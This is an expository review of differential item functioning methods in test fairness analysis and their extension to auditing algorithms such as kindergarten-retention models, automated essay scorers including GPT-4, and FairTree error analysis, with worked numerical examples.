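ETS sorts questions into three categories by the size and significance of delta. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules:

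- **A**: delta is not significantly different from zero, or its absolute value is below 1.0.
- **B**: everything that is neither A nor C.
- **C**: the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0.

A delta of −1.0 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53, and −1.5 to about 1.89. Question 17 is therefore in category B, which Zieky describes as small to moderate DIF.

A question's category also depends on how many people took the test. With half as many people and the same success rates, the chi-square for question 17 would be 1.9, and the question would move to category A. An A can therefore mean that the sample was too small to detect DIF. Even with all 400 people, the margin of error around −1.14 is about 1 point in each direction, so the true value could belong in any of the three categories.

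Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. Part of the reason is that if a question's true delta is −1.5, about half of all estimates will be closer to zero than that, however many people take the test. In a sample the size of the worked example's, an estimate would have to reach about 1.9 in absolute value to be significantly greater than 1.0.

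ETS uses the categories to choose questions. According to Zieky, its staff prefer category A and use B when they run short. They may include a C question only if the test plan requires it and a second reviewer agrees that the difference is not unfair. If ETS discovers a C question after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test examine it. ETS drops the question from the scoring if they think it may be unfair. The statistics also influence how new questions are written. Questions about military matters tend to be harder for women than for men with equal scores, so ETS avoids them in tests of general skills but keeps them in American history tests, which have to cover wars.

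### Logistic regression

The second method uses the same model as Cleary's test for a yes-or-no outcome, with the answer to one question in place of the outcome:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, X is the total score and G is 1 for the focal group. The auditor first tests whether b2 and b3 are both zero. The DIF is nonuniform if b3 differs from zero and uniform if only b2 does.

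For question 17, let X be 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band. Then b2 is −0.44 and b3 is only −0.10, which suggests uniform DIF. But the joint test of both coefficients gives 4.9, below its threshold of 5.99, so an auditor who followed this order would stop and report no DIF. Testing the group term alone, assuming b3 is zero, gives 4.8, above its threshold of 3.84. The joint test has less power to detect uniform DIF because it also tests for nonuniform DIF.

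The Mantel-Haenszel test has the opposite weakness. Suppose the high band were reversed, with 70 correct answers in the reference group and 80 in the focal group. The question would then favor the reference group among low scorers and the focal group among high scorers. The common odds ratio would be exactly 1, so the Mantel-Haenszel test would detect no DIF, while b3 would be 0.98 and significant when tested alone. *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) adds a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls along the score scale. In simulations, the combined rule detected DIF well without too many false alarms.

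### A method based on item response theory

Item response theory treats ability as an unobserved quantity and estimates it from a person's answers, together with the properties of each question. A common version of the model is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The difficulty *b* moves the curve left or right, the discrimination *a* sets its steepness, and *c* is the chance that a person with very little ability guesses correctly. When *c* is zero, a group difference in *b* alone is uniform DIF, and a group difference in *a* is nonuniform DIF.

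Suk and Han describe a method that Lim and colleagues published in 2022. The auditor fits one model to everybody, ignoring group. Each person's *residual* is their answer, coded 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus their predicted chance of success. If the model predicts a 60 percent chance at a certain level of ability, a correct answer has a residual of +0.4 and a wrong answer −0.6. If 70 percent of reference members and 50 percent of focal members at that level answer correctly, their average residuals are +0.1 and −0.1.

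A group difference in average residuals points to uniform DIF. When the curves cross, positive and negative residuals can cancel out in the average, so the method also compares squared residuals. A group with a flatter curve than the model's has larger squared residuals, because ability predicts its members' answers less well. A third statistic combines the two comparisons.

The method avoids score bands, but its results depend on the shape of the fitted curve. If the model fits badly at high ability and one group has more high-ability members, the groups' residuals can differ even without DIF. Cleary's test can give the same kind of false alarm when it fits straight lines to a curved relationship.

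### The circularity of matching

All these methods match people on ability, which the auditor usually has to infer from the test being audited. The score used to match people when checking question 17 therefore includes question 17 itself and any other questions that are unfair.

Leaving question 17 out of its own matching score creates another error, because the score on the other 39 questions measures ability imperfectly. Among people with equal scores, those from the group with higher average ability will tend to be slightly more able, and more of them will answer question 17 correctly even if it is fair. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, examined when the Mantel-Haenszel test agrees with the definition of DIF in terms of ability. If a fair question is left out of the score, the test wrongly shows it favoring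 the higher-ability group. Including the question removes this error under the Rasch model, in which all questions discriminate equally and nobody guesses. Under other models, the test can wrongly show the question favoring either group.

Including suspect questions in the total score causes a problem too. Among applicants with a total score of 28, the proportions who answered each of the forty questions correctly must add up to 28 in both groups. The gaps between the groups must therefore add up to zero, so if the focal group does worse on some questions, it must do better on others.

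Suppose ten of the forty questions are about baseball, and each lowers the focal group's chance of answering correctly by 12 percentage points. The average focal member loses 1.2 points on the test, so a focal member with a total of 28 is as able as a reference member with 29.2. If this extra ability helps equally on every question, it adds 3 percentage points to the chance of answering each one correctly. The baseball questions will then show a gap of only 9 percentage points, and the thirty fair questions will seem to favor the focal group by 3.

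### Purification and anchor items

*Purification*, also called refinement, is meant to correct this. The auditor runs a first analysis, removes the flagged questions from the matching score and runs the analysis again. ETS does this routinely, according to Zieky. If the first analysis flags all ten baseball questions and no others, the matching score no longer contains the bias, and the second analysis shows the full gap of 12 points.

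Purification works only if most of the questions are fair. If thirty of the forty questions were about baseball, each would show a gap of 3 percentage points, and the ten fair questions would seem to favor the focal group by 9. An auditor would then remove the fair questions and keep the biased ones. If all forty were about baseball, every gap would be zero, and the test would appear free of DIF even though the focal group lost nearly 5 points from its total score.

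Zwick's 2012 review found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF favors the same group, but can reduce it when questions favor different groups about equally. In that case the biases roughly cancel, so the total score is already a fair basis for matching, and removing questions makes it less reliable. Zwick recommended purification when nobody knows the likely pattern. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, also questioned the common assumption that purification always improves accuracy.

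Some auditors instead choose *anchor items*, questions they assume to be free of DIF, and use only these to put the groups on one scale. They need an assumption because item response theory models answers using the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b. If every question is 0.3 units harder for the focal group, the answers look exactly as they would if the group had 0.3 units less ability, and more data on those questions can't distinguish the two explanations. The auditor chooses between them by assuming that the anchor items are equally difficult for both groups. If that assumption is wrong, every later result will be wrong too.

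Zieky responds to the circularity by saying that test makers collect other evidence that the scores are valid. Such evidence is needed because only information from outside the test can reveal a bias that all its questions share. A DIF analysis that finds no problems is therefore no stronger than that outside evidence. Comparing scores with later grades does not rule out a shared bias, because a test that measures with bias can still make unbiased predictions.

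### What a flag means

A flag may be a false alarm. On a forty-question test with no DIF, a significance test at the 5 percent level will flag about two questions. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, concludes that when only about 5 percent of questions are flagged, many of the flags may be errors. Stricter thresholds would reduce these errors but also miss more real DIF. Comparing many intersecting groups makes false alarms more common, and *Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) adjusts the significance levels to address this.

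Real DIF may also be fair. Zieky imagines a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people by total score therefore matches them mainly on algebra, so if one group is better at geometry than at algebra, the geometry questions will show DIF. That doesn't make them unfair if the test is meant to cover geometry. Zieky also imagines a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with the same score. The question is fair on a licensing test for nurses, because every nurse should know the answer, but it might not be on a test of general knowledge. Statistics can't determine what a question is supposed to measure, so someone has to decide.

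Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a "necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias". This is true of DIF as defined, which compares people of equal ability, but not of the DIF an auditor can detect, because no question would be flagged on a test where every question is equally biased.

### Recent work on causes

*On the Complex Sources of Differential Item Functioning* (2025) points out that a question can show DIF on several background characteristics at once. A difference between men and women might therefore come from differences in language or schooling. Suk (2026) argues in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that ordinary DIF analysis can reveal a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data.

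Suk and Lyu's *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2026) instead defines DIF causally, by distinguishing two ways that belonging to a group can affect an answer. To solve one question on New York State's 2019 algebra exam, students had to know how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. Students still learning English may have understood less of their mathematics lessons and so learned less algebra. This path runs through ability and is permissible under the definition, but only in the sense that the question is not at fault, since the unequal teaching may itself be unjust. These students may also know the algebra but not the word "tricycle". This second path bypasses ability, and only it counts as causal DIF.

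Matching people on ability is meant to block the path through ability, so Suk overstates the difference between ordinary DIF and the causal approach in saying that ordinary DIF mixes the two paths. If the match were perfect and nothing else influenced both group and answer, ordinary DIF would measure the direct path. The causal approach is most useful for making the auditor list what else might interfere, such as family income or immigration status.

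Another difficulty is that many statisticians consider it meaningless to ask what a girl would have answered had she been a boy, because nobody can assign sex in an experiment. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu therefore replace the group with something that people could change. This is exposure to sports for the basketball question and vocabulary for the bicycle question. A question has *separable DIF* if people of the same ability would have a different chance of answering it correctly with that exposure or vocabulary than without it.

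To estimate this from ordinary test data, Suk and Lyu assume that the changeable component always matches group membership. In the basketball example, every boy would have had high exposure to male-dominated sports and every girl low exposure. They think this was probably strictly true in the 1980s, but that is hard to believe because many girls played basketball. They also assume that changing the component would not change ability, and that the auditor has measured everything else that affects both group membership and the answer.

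Suk and Lyu tried their method on a 12-question mathematics test that 2,200 American adults had taken. One question gave taxi fares per "quarter mile" and another gave book prices per "dozen". They divided people by whether they had scored at least half marks on a vocabulary test, adjusted for income and college education, and estimated ability from the other ten questions. Their method flagged both questions, as did the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression. They concluded that weak vocabulary had caused the differential item functioning and that the questions should be revised.

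The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Because the groups were defined by vocabulary scores, the differences on the two flagged questions could come from something that goes with vocabulary, such as reading speed. Ten questions also measure ability poorly. In Suk and Lyu's simulations, results based on 60 anchor items were close to those based on true ability, but results based on 30 were less close. If people with larger vocabularies were also somewhat better at mathematics than their scores on the ten questions showed, they would do better on the flagged questions even if the wording made no difference.

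The causal methods also need a lot of data. Suk and Lyu simulated differential item functioning with an odds ratio of about 1.65, close to that of question 17. With 1,000 people and ability known exactly, the method detected it in 47 percent of trials. A version for groups that differ in ability detected it in only 13 percent of trials with 1,000 people and in 78 percent with 4,000.

An experiment would give better evidence with fewer assumptions. A test maker could give a random half of students a version of the bicycle question that states how many wheels each vehicle has. If the gap between English learners and other students of equal ability is smaller on that version, the vocabulary caused at least part of the gap on the original question.

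## Applying differential item functioning to algorithms

A program that predicts loan repayment or scores essays has no test questions, so an auditor applying DIF must compare something else between groups. Researchers have compared decisions, input features, scores and prediction errors. Each choice also changes what the auditor can match people on.

| What the auditor compares | Among people who are equal on | Needs a recorded outcome or label |
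|---|---|---|
| Decisions | An attribute the auditor considers legitimate | No |
| Input features | The model's score or a human rating | Only if matching on a rating |
| Model scores | The training label or a human rating | Yes |
| Prediction errors | Nothing | Yes |

### Decisions

Suk and Han put the program's decision in the place of the answer to a test question. In the place of ability they put a *fair attribute*, one or more characteristics that may legitimately influence the decision. If D is 1 when the program recommends an action and W is the fair attribute, the program shows *differential algorithmic functioning* (DAF) when

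P(D = 1 | W, reference group) ≠ P(D = 1 | W, focal group) for at least one value of W

*Conditional statistical parity*, an earlier criterion from machine learning, requires equal decision rates among people with the same legitimate risk factors. It is identical to the absence of DAF if the auditor picks the same attributes for both. Suk and Han added the distinction between uniform and nonuniform differences, and tests for each.

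The distinction matters because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a program recommends which children should repeat kindergarten, and half of each sex has low test scores and half has high scores. Among low scorers, it holds back 30 percent of boys and 40 percent of girls. Among high scorers, it holds back 20 percent of boys and 10 percent of girls. The overall rate is 25 percent for both sexes, but the program shows nonuniform DAF.

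Error rates can miss DAF too. Suppose teachers held back 20 percent of boys and 10 percent of girls with the same test scores, and a program learns to reproduce their decisions exactly. Measured against those decisions, the program makes no errors for either sex, and it also passes Cleary's test. It still shows DAF, because a boy's odds of repeating the year are 2.25 times those of a girl with the same scores.

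Suk and Han adapt three DIF methods. For the Mantel-Haenszel test, the auditor sorts people into bands by the fair attribute. For logistic regression, the fair attribute replaces the total test score. The residual method requires a bigger change because item response theory models answers to questions, not decisions. Suk and Han replace it with a "super learner", which combines several machine learning models to estimate the decision rate at each level of the fair attribute without using group membership. The auditor then compares the groups' residuals as before. If the auditor matches people on the recorded outcome instead of a fair attribute, the same calculations test for separation.

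Suk and Han tried the methods on simulated groups of 1,000 people each. When the DAF was nonuniform and balanced, as in the kindergarten example, the logistic regression test for a slope difference detected it in 86 to 88 percent of trials. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged about 5 percent, no more than expected by chance, and a comparison of overall decision rates flagged 3 to 4 percent.

However, they are too reassuring when they write that the Mantel-Haenszel test's rate of false alarms does not depend on how the auditor draws the bands. Wide bands can cause false alarms here, as in DIF analysis, if the groups differ on the fair attribute. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the two groups apparently had the same distribution of the fair attribute, judging by their equal overall decision rates when there was no DAF.

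### Holding children back in kindergarten

Suk and Han applied DAF to data from a national study of American children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the records of 11,532 children to predict which children would repeat the year. Its 60 inputs included test scores, teachers' ratings, family circumstances, gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity and poverty.

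The fair attribute was academic achievement, summarized from six tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge. The program's decision was to hold back every child whose predicted probability exceeded a cutoff. The cutoffs tested ranged from 0.25 to 0.50.

Overall decision rates differed significantly by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty at every cutoff. Among children with equal achievement, logistic regression and the residual method both detected nonuniform DAF by gender, race and ethnicity at cutoffs up to 0.40. Only the residual method detected nonuniform DAF by poverty. Suk and Han suggest that this method may be more sensitive, but the result may also be a false positive. In their simulations, one of the method's statistics indicated nonuniform DAF in about 10 percent of trials where the DAF was uniform, twice the intended rate.

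They conclude that a cutoff above 0.40 can make the program free of DAF. The evidence is weak because few children repeat kindergarten and the program would hold back even fewer with a higher cutoff, which makes a difference between groups harder to detect among children with equal scores. The results are also mostly significance levels, which do not show how many more children in one group would have repeated the year.

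The meaning of the gender result depends on what the fair attribute leaves out. Suk and Han note that schools also hold children back for developmental immaturity, but their fair attribute contains only test scores. If the program held back more boys because teachers rated them as having less self-control, the result would be DAF on achievement, but a school that considers maturity a legitimate reason to hold children back would not call the difference unfair.

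Imperfect tests can also produce DAF, for the same reason that leaving a question out of its own matching score can produce false signs of DIF. The random forest could use the teachers' ratings to detect that children in a lower-achieving group know slightly less than others with the same test scores, and so hold back more of them.

### Who chooses the fair attribute

Suk and Han leave the choice of which attributes to match people on to researchers who know the subject. When such knowledge is limited, they would let researchers choose using statistics, such as how much an attribute improves a model's accuracy. That could hide discrimination. If a lender's program relied on postcodes in a segregated city, postcodes would explain its decisions very well. An auditor who matched applicants on postcode for that reason would remove much of the difference between racial groups from the comparison.

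A legitimate attribute can still be a biased measure. Suppose a kindergarten test scores children who are still learning English 5 points too low for what they know, and a program holds back every child who scores below 40. An English learner who should score 44 gets 39 and repeats the year, while a native speaker with the same knowledge moves on. The program shows no differential algorithmic functioning (DAF), because children with equal scores get the same decision. If it used teachers' ratings to correct the error and promoted the English learner, it would show DAF in favor of English learners.

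A DIF analysis has the same weakness when every question on a test is equally biased. DAF lets the auditor take the matching variable from outside the program, but this helps only if the outside measure is less biased than the program. An auditor should therefore have separate evidence that the fair attribute measures all groups equally well, and should report how the results change when different attributes are used.

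### Input features

In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in machine learning, and suggested one that works on a model's inputs. The auditor takes people with the same model score and compares a feature between groups:

P(feature | model score, group)

When differential item functioning is applied to an algorithm, a feature replaces the test question and the model's score replaces the total test score. In one example, an auditor compares the incomes of loan applicants from different groups who have the same predicted chance of repaying.

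Suppose a lender's score adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income and 1 point for every year of credit history. Among applicants with equal scores, group B earns $10,000 less on average than group A. Group B must have two more years of credit history on average, because the weighted differences have to add up to zero. Group differences on individual test questions balance in the same way among people with equal total scores.

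The comparison helps an auditor decide which inputs to examine, while error rates might show only that the model performs badly for group B. In this case, the auditor could check whether the lender's file omits income that group B earns in cash. The gap proves nothing by itself, however, because the groups may really differ in income and credit history, and even a correct model can produce such gaps.

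Matching people on something other than the model's score makes the comparison easier to interpret. This is possible in essay scoring, where human raters have usually graded some of the essays. The testing company ETS scores essays with a program called e-rater. *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023) describes it as a linear regression on ten features, including the rate of grammatical errors, the organization of the essay and the sophistication of its vocabulary.

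Suppose an auditor compares essays that human raters gave a 4. Those by English learners contain two more grammatical errors per 100 words than the others, because the raters overlooked small mistakes that did not affect the meaning. If the program deducts 0.1 points for each error per 100 words, the English learners' essays will score 0.2 points lower unless another feature offsets this. The auditor can trace the gap to grammatical errors and ask whether they should count for so much.

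*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) recommends a check of this kind, *differential feature functioning*, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2017. It recommends the check only for programs whose features linguists designed to match the scoring guide. Other programs use thousands of word sequences, or numbers taken from inside a language model, which nobody could interpret one by one. For these programs, the paper suggests highlighting the words that most influenced a score and having experts compare the results across groups.

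### The model as a measuring instrument

Tay and colleagues, who match people on the training label, define *machine learning measurement bias* as a group difference in how the trained model functions. It can appear as different predicted scores for people with the same label, as a difference in accuracy between groups, or as both. They describe several ways to look for it:

- **Compare people with the same label.** This is the most direct method, but it requires enough members of each group at every level of the label.
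- **Compare whole distributions.** The auditor checks whether the gap between the groups' average predictions is larger or smaller than the gap between their average labels. Errors that cancel out will escape this check.
- **Compare accuracy.** A common measure is the correlation between prediction and label, which range restriction can distort.
- **Fit a regression line for each group.** The auditor predicts the model's score from the label and tests for differences in slope and intercept.

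Predicting the score from the label is the converse regression that Thorndike mentioned, so it can show a gap between groups even when a model passes Cleary's test. This is less likely when the groups have the same distribution of labels, which is the case Tay and colleagues mostly discuss.

Calling a difference in accuracy "measurement bias" uses the term more broadly than usual. A model can predict personality less accurately for one group without scoring its members too high or too low on average. The inaccuracy can still harm them because it makes decisions about them more random, but the remedy is usually better data on the group rather than an adjustment to its scores.

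Tay and colleagues' framework is most useful for tracing a difference to its cause. They list four places where the data can introduce bias, and any of them could affect a program that rates job applicants' extraversion from video interviews. The people who supplied the training labels may have rated one group unfairly. People may show a different side of their personality in an interview than in everyday life, and this difference may be larger in one group. Equally extraverted people from different groups may express it differently. The software may also measure a behavior, such as loudness, less accurately for some voices. Bias can also arise in training, if the relation between the features and the label differs between groups.

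Speech recognition is a real example of inaccurate measurement. LaFlair and colleagues, who describe the Duolingo English Test in *Computational Psychometrics for Digital-First Assessments*, warn that most speech recognition systems are not trained on recordings of second-language speakers. A scoring program that relies on such a system may penalize people whose accents human listeners easily understand. They therefore consider DIF analysis of automated grades imperative.

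### Automated essay scores

Testing companies usually evaluate a scoring program by its agreement with human graders. In 2019, according to LaFlair and colleagues, the Duolingo test's first program for grading writing agreed with the average human grade at a kappa of 0.82, while the human graders agreed with each other at 0.79. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The comparison slightly favors the program, because an average of several grades contains less random error than one person's grade. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the program scores each group accurately, because it would hardly change if a group making up 5 percent of test takers received half a point too little.

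Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, brought psychometric methods to this problem. Johnson and McCaffrey continued the work in their 2023 chapter by asking what an auditor should match essays on. Their answer is the *true score*, the average grade an essay would get from all possible raters. One rater's grade is the true score plus random error:

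H = T + e

The reliability of a single grade is the share of its variance that comes from the true score. To estimate it, the auditor needs some essays that two people have graded.

Matching essays on a single grade can make a fair program look biased. Suppose the true scores of two groups average 4.0 and 3.5, and a single grade has a reliability of 0.8. Suppose also that true scores and grading errors follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups. Among essays with the same grade, the lower-scoring group's true scores will then average 0.1 points below the other group's, because its essays are more likely to have reached that grade through a favorable error. A program that gave every essay its exact true score would therefore appear to underscore that group by 0.1 points.

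Johnson and McCaffrey accept both separation and sufficiency as definitions of a fair score, with the true score as the outcome. Separation corresponds to an item without DIF, with the true score in place of ability. They reject independence because requiring equal average scores would be unfair to a group that writes better.

The choice of matching variable can also reverse the result. Suppose a strong writer has a bad day and writes an essay that deserves only a 4, but the program gives some credit for the writer's good grammar. If one group has more strong writers, its members will get higher machine scores than others whose essays deserve the same grade. The scores then violate separation for that essay, but they may still be fair as a measure of general writing ability, which the whole test is supposed to measure.

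All of this assumes that the human raters are fair. Johnson and McCaffrey argue that when a testing company assigns raters at random, a test taker's group can affect a grade only through the true score. This is correct, but random assignment offers less protection than it seems to, because the true score is itself an average of human grades. If most raters mark down essays that use a certain dialect, the true scores of those essays will be too low, and a program that copies the raters will pass the audit.

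### Language models as essay scorers

A general-purpose language model can grade an essay without learning from human grades. Casabianca and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken. They had it grade essays from the GRE, TOEFL and Praxis, giving it the question and scoring guide with each essay. To measure agreement, they used a version of kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements.

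| Test | GPT-4 and human raters | e-rater and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | .76 | .88 |
| Praxis | .67 | .84 |
| TOEFL | .55 | .60 |

On GRE and Praxis essays, GPT-4 avoided extreme grades. Its median grade was one point higher than the human grade for essays that human raters gave a 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower for essays they gave a 6.

The usual fairness check for a scoring program is the *standardized mean difference*, which compares a group's average machine score with its average human grade. Suppose human raters give a 3 or less to 60 percent of group B's essays and 20 percent of group A's, and a program reproduces the human grades except that it adds a point to each of these essays. Group B's average rises by 0.6 points and group A's by 0.2, so the program appears to favor group B. But when essays are matched by human grade, both groups get the same machine scores. The program's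 error depends on the quality of the essay, so adjusting each group's scores separately would be a mistake.

Casabianca and colleagues had too few essays to compare groups, so their study does not show whether GPT-4 graded any group unfairly. To find out, they describe running a DIF analysis on the human grades and then on the machine grades. Suppose that, among test takers with equal ability, English learners get 0.1 points less than others from human raters and 0.3 points less from the program. The 0.1-point gap may come from the essay question or the raters, and the additional 0.2 points come from the program. Without human grades, an auditor can run only the second analysis and cannot tell whether the question or the program is unfair.

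A language model may also give the same essay different grades on different occasions. In a separate consistency check, GPT-4 did so even at the setting that minimizes randomness, while a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training did not. Casabianca and colleagues recommend checking whether this inconsistency affects some groups more than others. Group averages would not reveal such a difference, because the errors can cancel out.

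### Prediction errors

Every method so far requires the auditor to name the groups in advance. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a branch of DIF research that searches for them. Psychometricians use *Rasch trees* to find groups for whom questions differ in difficulty, such as men under 34. FairTree searches in the same way for groups in which a model's prediction errors differ, and is meant to distinguish differences in average error (*bias*) from differences in the spread of errors (*variance*).

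Debelak recommends a version that uses a *fluctuation test*. To test whether errors depend on age, it works as follows:

1. Subtract each person's outcome from the prediction, then subtract the average of these errors from each one.
2. Sort people by age and add up the errors from youngest to oldest, keeping a running total.
3. Divide the largest absolute value of the running total by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of people.
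4. Compare the result with 1.36, the threshold at the 5 percent level.

If errors are unrelated to age, their running total fluctuates around zero. If the model overpredicts for young people, the total rises until the age at which overprediction stops, then falls. The peak shows where to divide the sample, so nobody has to choose age bands in advance.

Suppose there are 400 people and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Errors average 0.1 above the overall mean in the younger half and 0.1 below it in the older half. At the midpoint, the running total is about 200 × 0.1 = 20. Dividing by 0.5 × √400 = 10 gives 2.0, which is significant. With 100 people, the same difference would give 1.0, and the test would usually not detect it.

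The test for variance removes any difference in average error that the first test found, then repeats the procedure with squared errors. With several characteristics, FairTree corrects for the number of tests, splits the sample on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a difference, and then searches each part again.

The test is more sensitive than a comparison of overall error because it keeps the direction of the errors. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in two groups, but one group's predictions are 0.25 too low on average. Mean squared error, a common measure of overall error, is 0.31 in that group and 0.25 in the other, a difference that is easy to miss in a small sample. The shift in average error is half a standard deviation, which is easier to detect. This greater sensitivity probably explains much of the fluctuation test's advantage in Debelak's simulations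 over methods that use squared error.

In one set of simulations with 500 people, the average error in a minority group differed by 0.25 from that in the majority. The fluctuation test detected this difference in about 91 percent of trials when the minority had 100 members, but in only 32 percent when it had 50. An alternative version of FairTree, which repeatedly shuffles group membership and compares squared errors, detected it in 28 and 19 percent of trials, respectively. When there was no difference, the fluctuation test gave a false alarm in 2 to 5 percent of trials.

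Detecting a difference is easier than identifying which group it affects. In another simulation, an essay scoring program penalized one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. With 600 essays, the fluctuation test always found a problem, but it correctly identified the topic as the source only 66 percent of the time. In the other cases, an auditor who took the result at face value might accuse the program of sex bias and leave the unfair topic in the test.

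FairTree also omits matching, the central step of a DIF analysis. It does not compare people with equal ability or equal scores, so its test for bias examines only average errors and can miss crossing regression lines. Because errors depend on the recorded outcome, FairTree cannot detect bias in that outcome, whereas DAF sometimes can.

Debelak illustrated the method with US census data. A random forest predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with an accuracy of 85.5 percent. Debelak then planted two faults in its predictions for a held-out sample of about 9,000 people, adding 0.35 to the prediction for everyone under 25 and random noise to the prediction for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree's fluctuation test found both faults and did not flag a control variable made by shuffling people's ages. It also found a difference by education that Debelak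 had not planted. The search did not include sex or race, so the illustration does not show that the income model was otherwise fair.

The fluctuation test classified both planted faults as a mixture of bias and variance, although one was pure bias and the other pure noise. Debelak suggests this happened because even minor differences become significant in such a large sample. For age, another reason is probably that the variance of errors in predicting a yes-or-no outcome depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose 5 percent of people under 25 and 30 percent of older people earn more than $50,000, and a model gives everyone the correct probability for their age group. The variance of its errors is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, for the younger group and 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, for the older group. Debelak interprets high variance in a group as a sign that the model has not learned enough about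 it, but for yes-or-no outcomes, an auditor should first check whether the difference in variance between groups is larger than the base rates alone would produce.

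## Why unbiased measurement and unbiased prediction can conflict

If two groups differ on the construct, a test that measures both in exactly the same way will usually fail Cleary's test, and a test that passes may be scoring one group too low. This happens because scores contain random error.

### What unreliable scores do to the regression lines

Suppose a test measures a construct, numerical reasoning, equally well in groups A and B. Each score X is the person's true level of the construct plus a random error, such as a lucky guess, that averages zero. The outcome Y rises by b for every unit of the construct in both groups. Both groups' scores also have the same reliability, r, which is the share of score variance within a group that comes from the construct. Group A's average on the construct is d higher than group B's.

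The regression lines follow in three steps:

1. Someone with a high score has probably had some luck, so the best estimate of their true level lies between their score and their group's average, m. The psychologist Truman Kelley gave the formula in 1927: (1 − r)m + rX.
2. The outcome depends on the true level with slope b. At score X, the average outcome is therefore b(1 − r)m + brX, plus a constant that is the same for both groups.
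3. Both lines have the slope br. Only the term b(1 − r)m differs, so the lines are parallel and the gap between them is b(1 − r)d.

Let b be 1 and r be 0.8, and let the construct average 1 in group A and 0 in group B, so that d is also 1. Among people who score 1, the average outcome is 1.0 in group A but only 0.8 in group B, because more of those in group B reached that score by luck. The gap is the same at every score, so group A's line overpredicts group B by 0.2 throughout. A common line overpredicts group B by less, about 0.08 on average if the groups are equal in size and the construct has a standard deviation of 1 in each.

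This effect explains the spurious intercept differences that Aguinis and colleagues warned about. By their calculation, a study would report one about 12 percent of the time with 250 people and 46 percent of the time with 1,500. Chance would not make such findings more common as samples grow, though they attribute them to "chance alone". The groups have the same intercept when the outcome is regressed on the construct but different intercepts when it is regressed on the score, so anyone who predicts from the score will make the error, which in their example is about a tenth of a standard deviation of the outcome.

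The relevant reliability is the one among the people the tool is used on. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) point out in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that students choose which colleges to apply to, so a college's applicants resemble one another more than students in general do. Suppose a test has a reliability of .95 among all students. If the construct's standard deviation is half as large among one college's applicants and the random error is unchanged, the reliability falls to about .83. The same difference in construct averages then produces a gap more than three times as large.

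Unequal reliability can also make the slopes differ. If b is 1 and the reliability is .9 in one group and .7 in the other, the slopes are 0.9 and 0.7, even though the construct predicts the outcome equally well in both. Aguinis and Culpepper note that Dahlke and Sackett found lower reliability for Black students than for White students.

### Millsap's results

The psychologist Roger Millsap worked out the general relation between measurement invariance and *prediction invariance*, in which every group has the same regression line. His main results assume that a single construct underlies both the test and the outcome, and that each has a linear relationship with it. They also use a strict form of measurement invariance, in which people at the same level of the construct have the same average score and the same spread of errors in every group.

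If the test and the outcome both meet this condition, the groups can share a regression line only if they have the same average and variance on the construct. A difference in averages moves the lines apart, and a difference in variance changes the test's reliability and therefore the slope. The exceptions are unusual, such as a test with no random error or an outcome unrelated to the construct. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which intercepts can differ when the slopes are equal and measurement is invariant.

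It follows that if groups differ on the construct but share a regression line, something in the test or the outcome is not invariant. Suppose the test in the example also scores every member of group B too low by a fixed amount:

| Points by which the test scores group B too low | Group B's average outcome compared with group A's, at equal scores | Result of Cleary's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 lower | Overpredicts group B |
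| 0.10 | 0.12 lower | Overpredicts group B |
| 0.25 | Equal | No bias |
| 0.50 | 0.20 higher | Underpredicts group B |

A test that scores every member of group B a quarter of a point too low passes Cleary's test perfectly. If it scores them only a tenth of a point too low, it understates their ability but still overpredicts their outcomes. Overprediction of a minority group's grades or job ratings is therefore not evidence that a test measures the group fairly. Borsboom and colleagues describe Millsap's observation that a test maker could, absurdly, remove predictive bias by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

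They go too far, however, in saying that equal regression lines must mean a biased test whenever the groups differ on the construct, because the outcome measure could be biased instead. If supervisors rated group B 0.2 points higher than equally able members of group A, a fair test could also produce equal regression lines. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, misstate the result differently, writing that when groups differ on the construct, the absence of measurement invariance necessarily implies prediction invariance. But a test that scores group B half a point too low lacks both kinds of invariance.

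Comparing correlations would not reveal the bias either. *Biased test items and differential validity* presents a simple model of a profoundly biased test taken by two groups with identical ability. In the model, the test's correlation with the outcome differed so little between the groups that a standard study would hardly ever have detected the difference.

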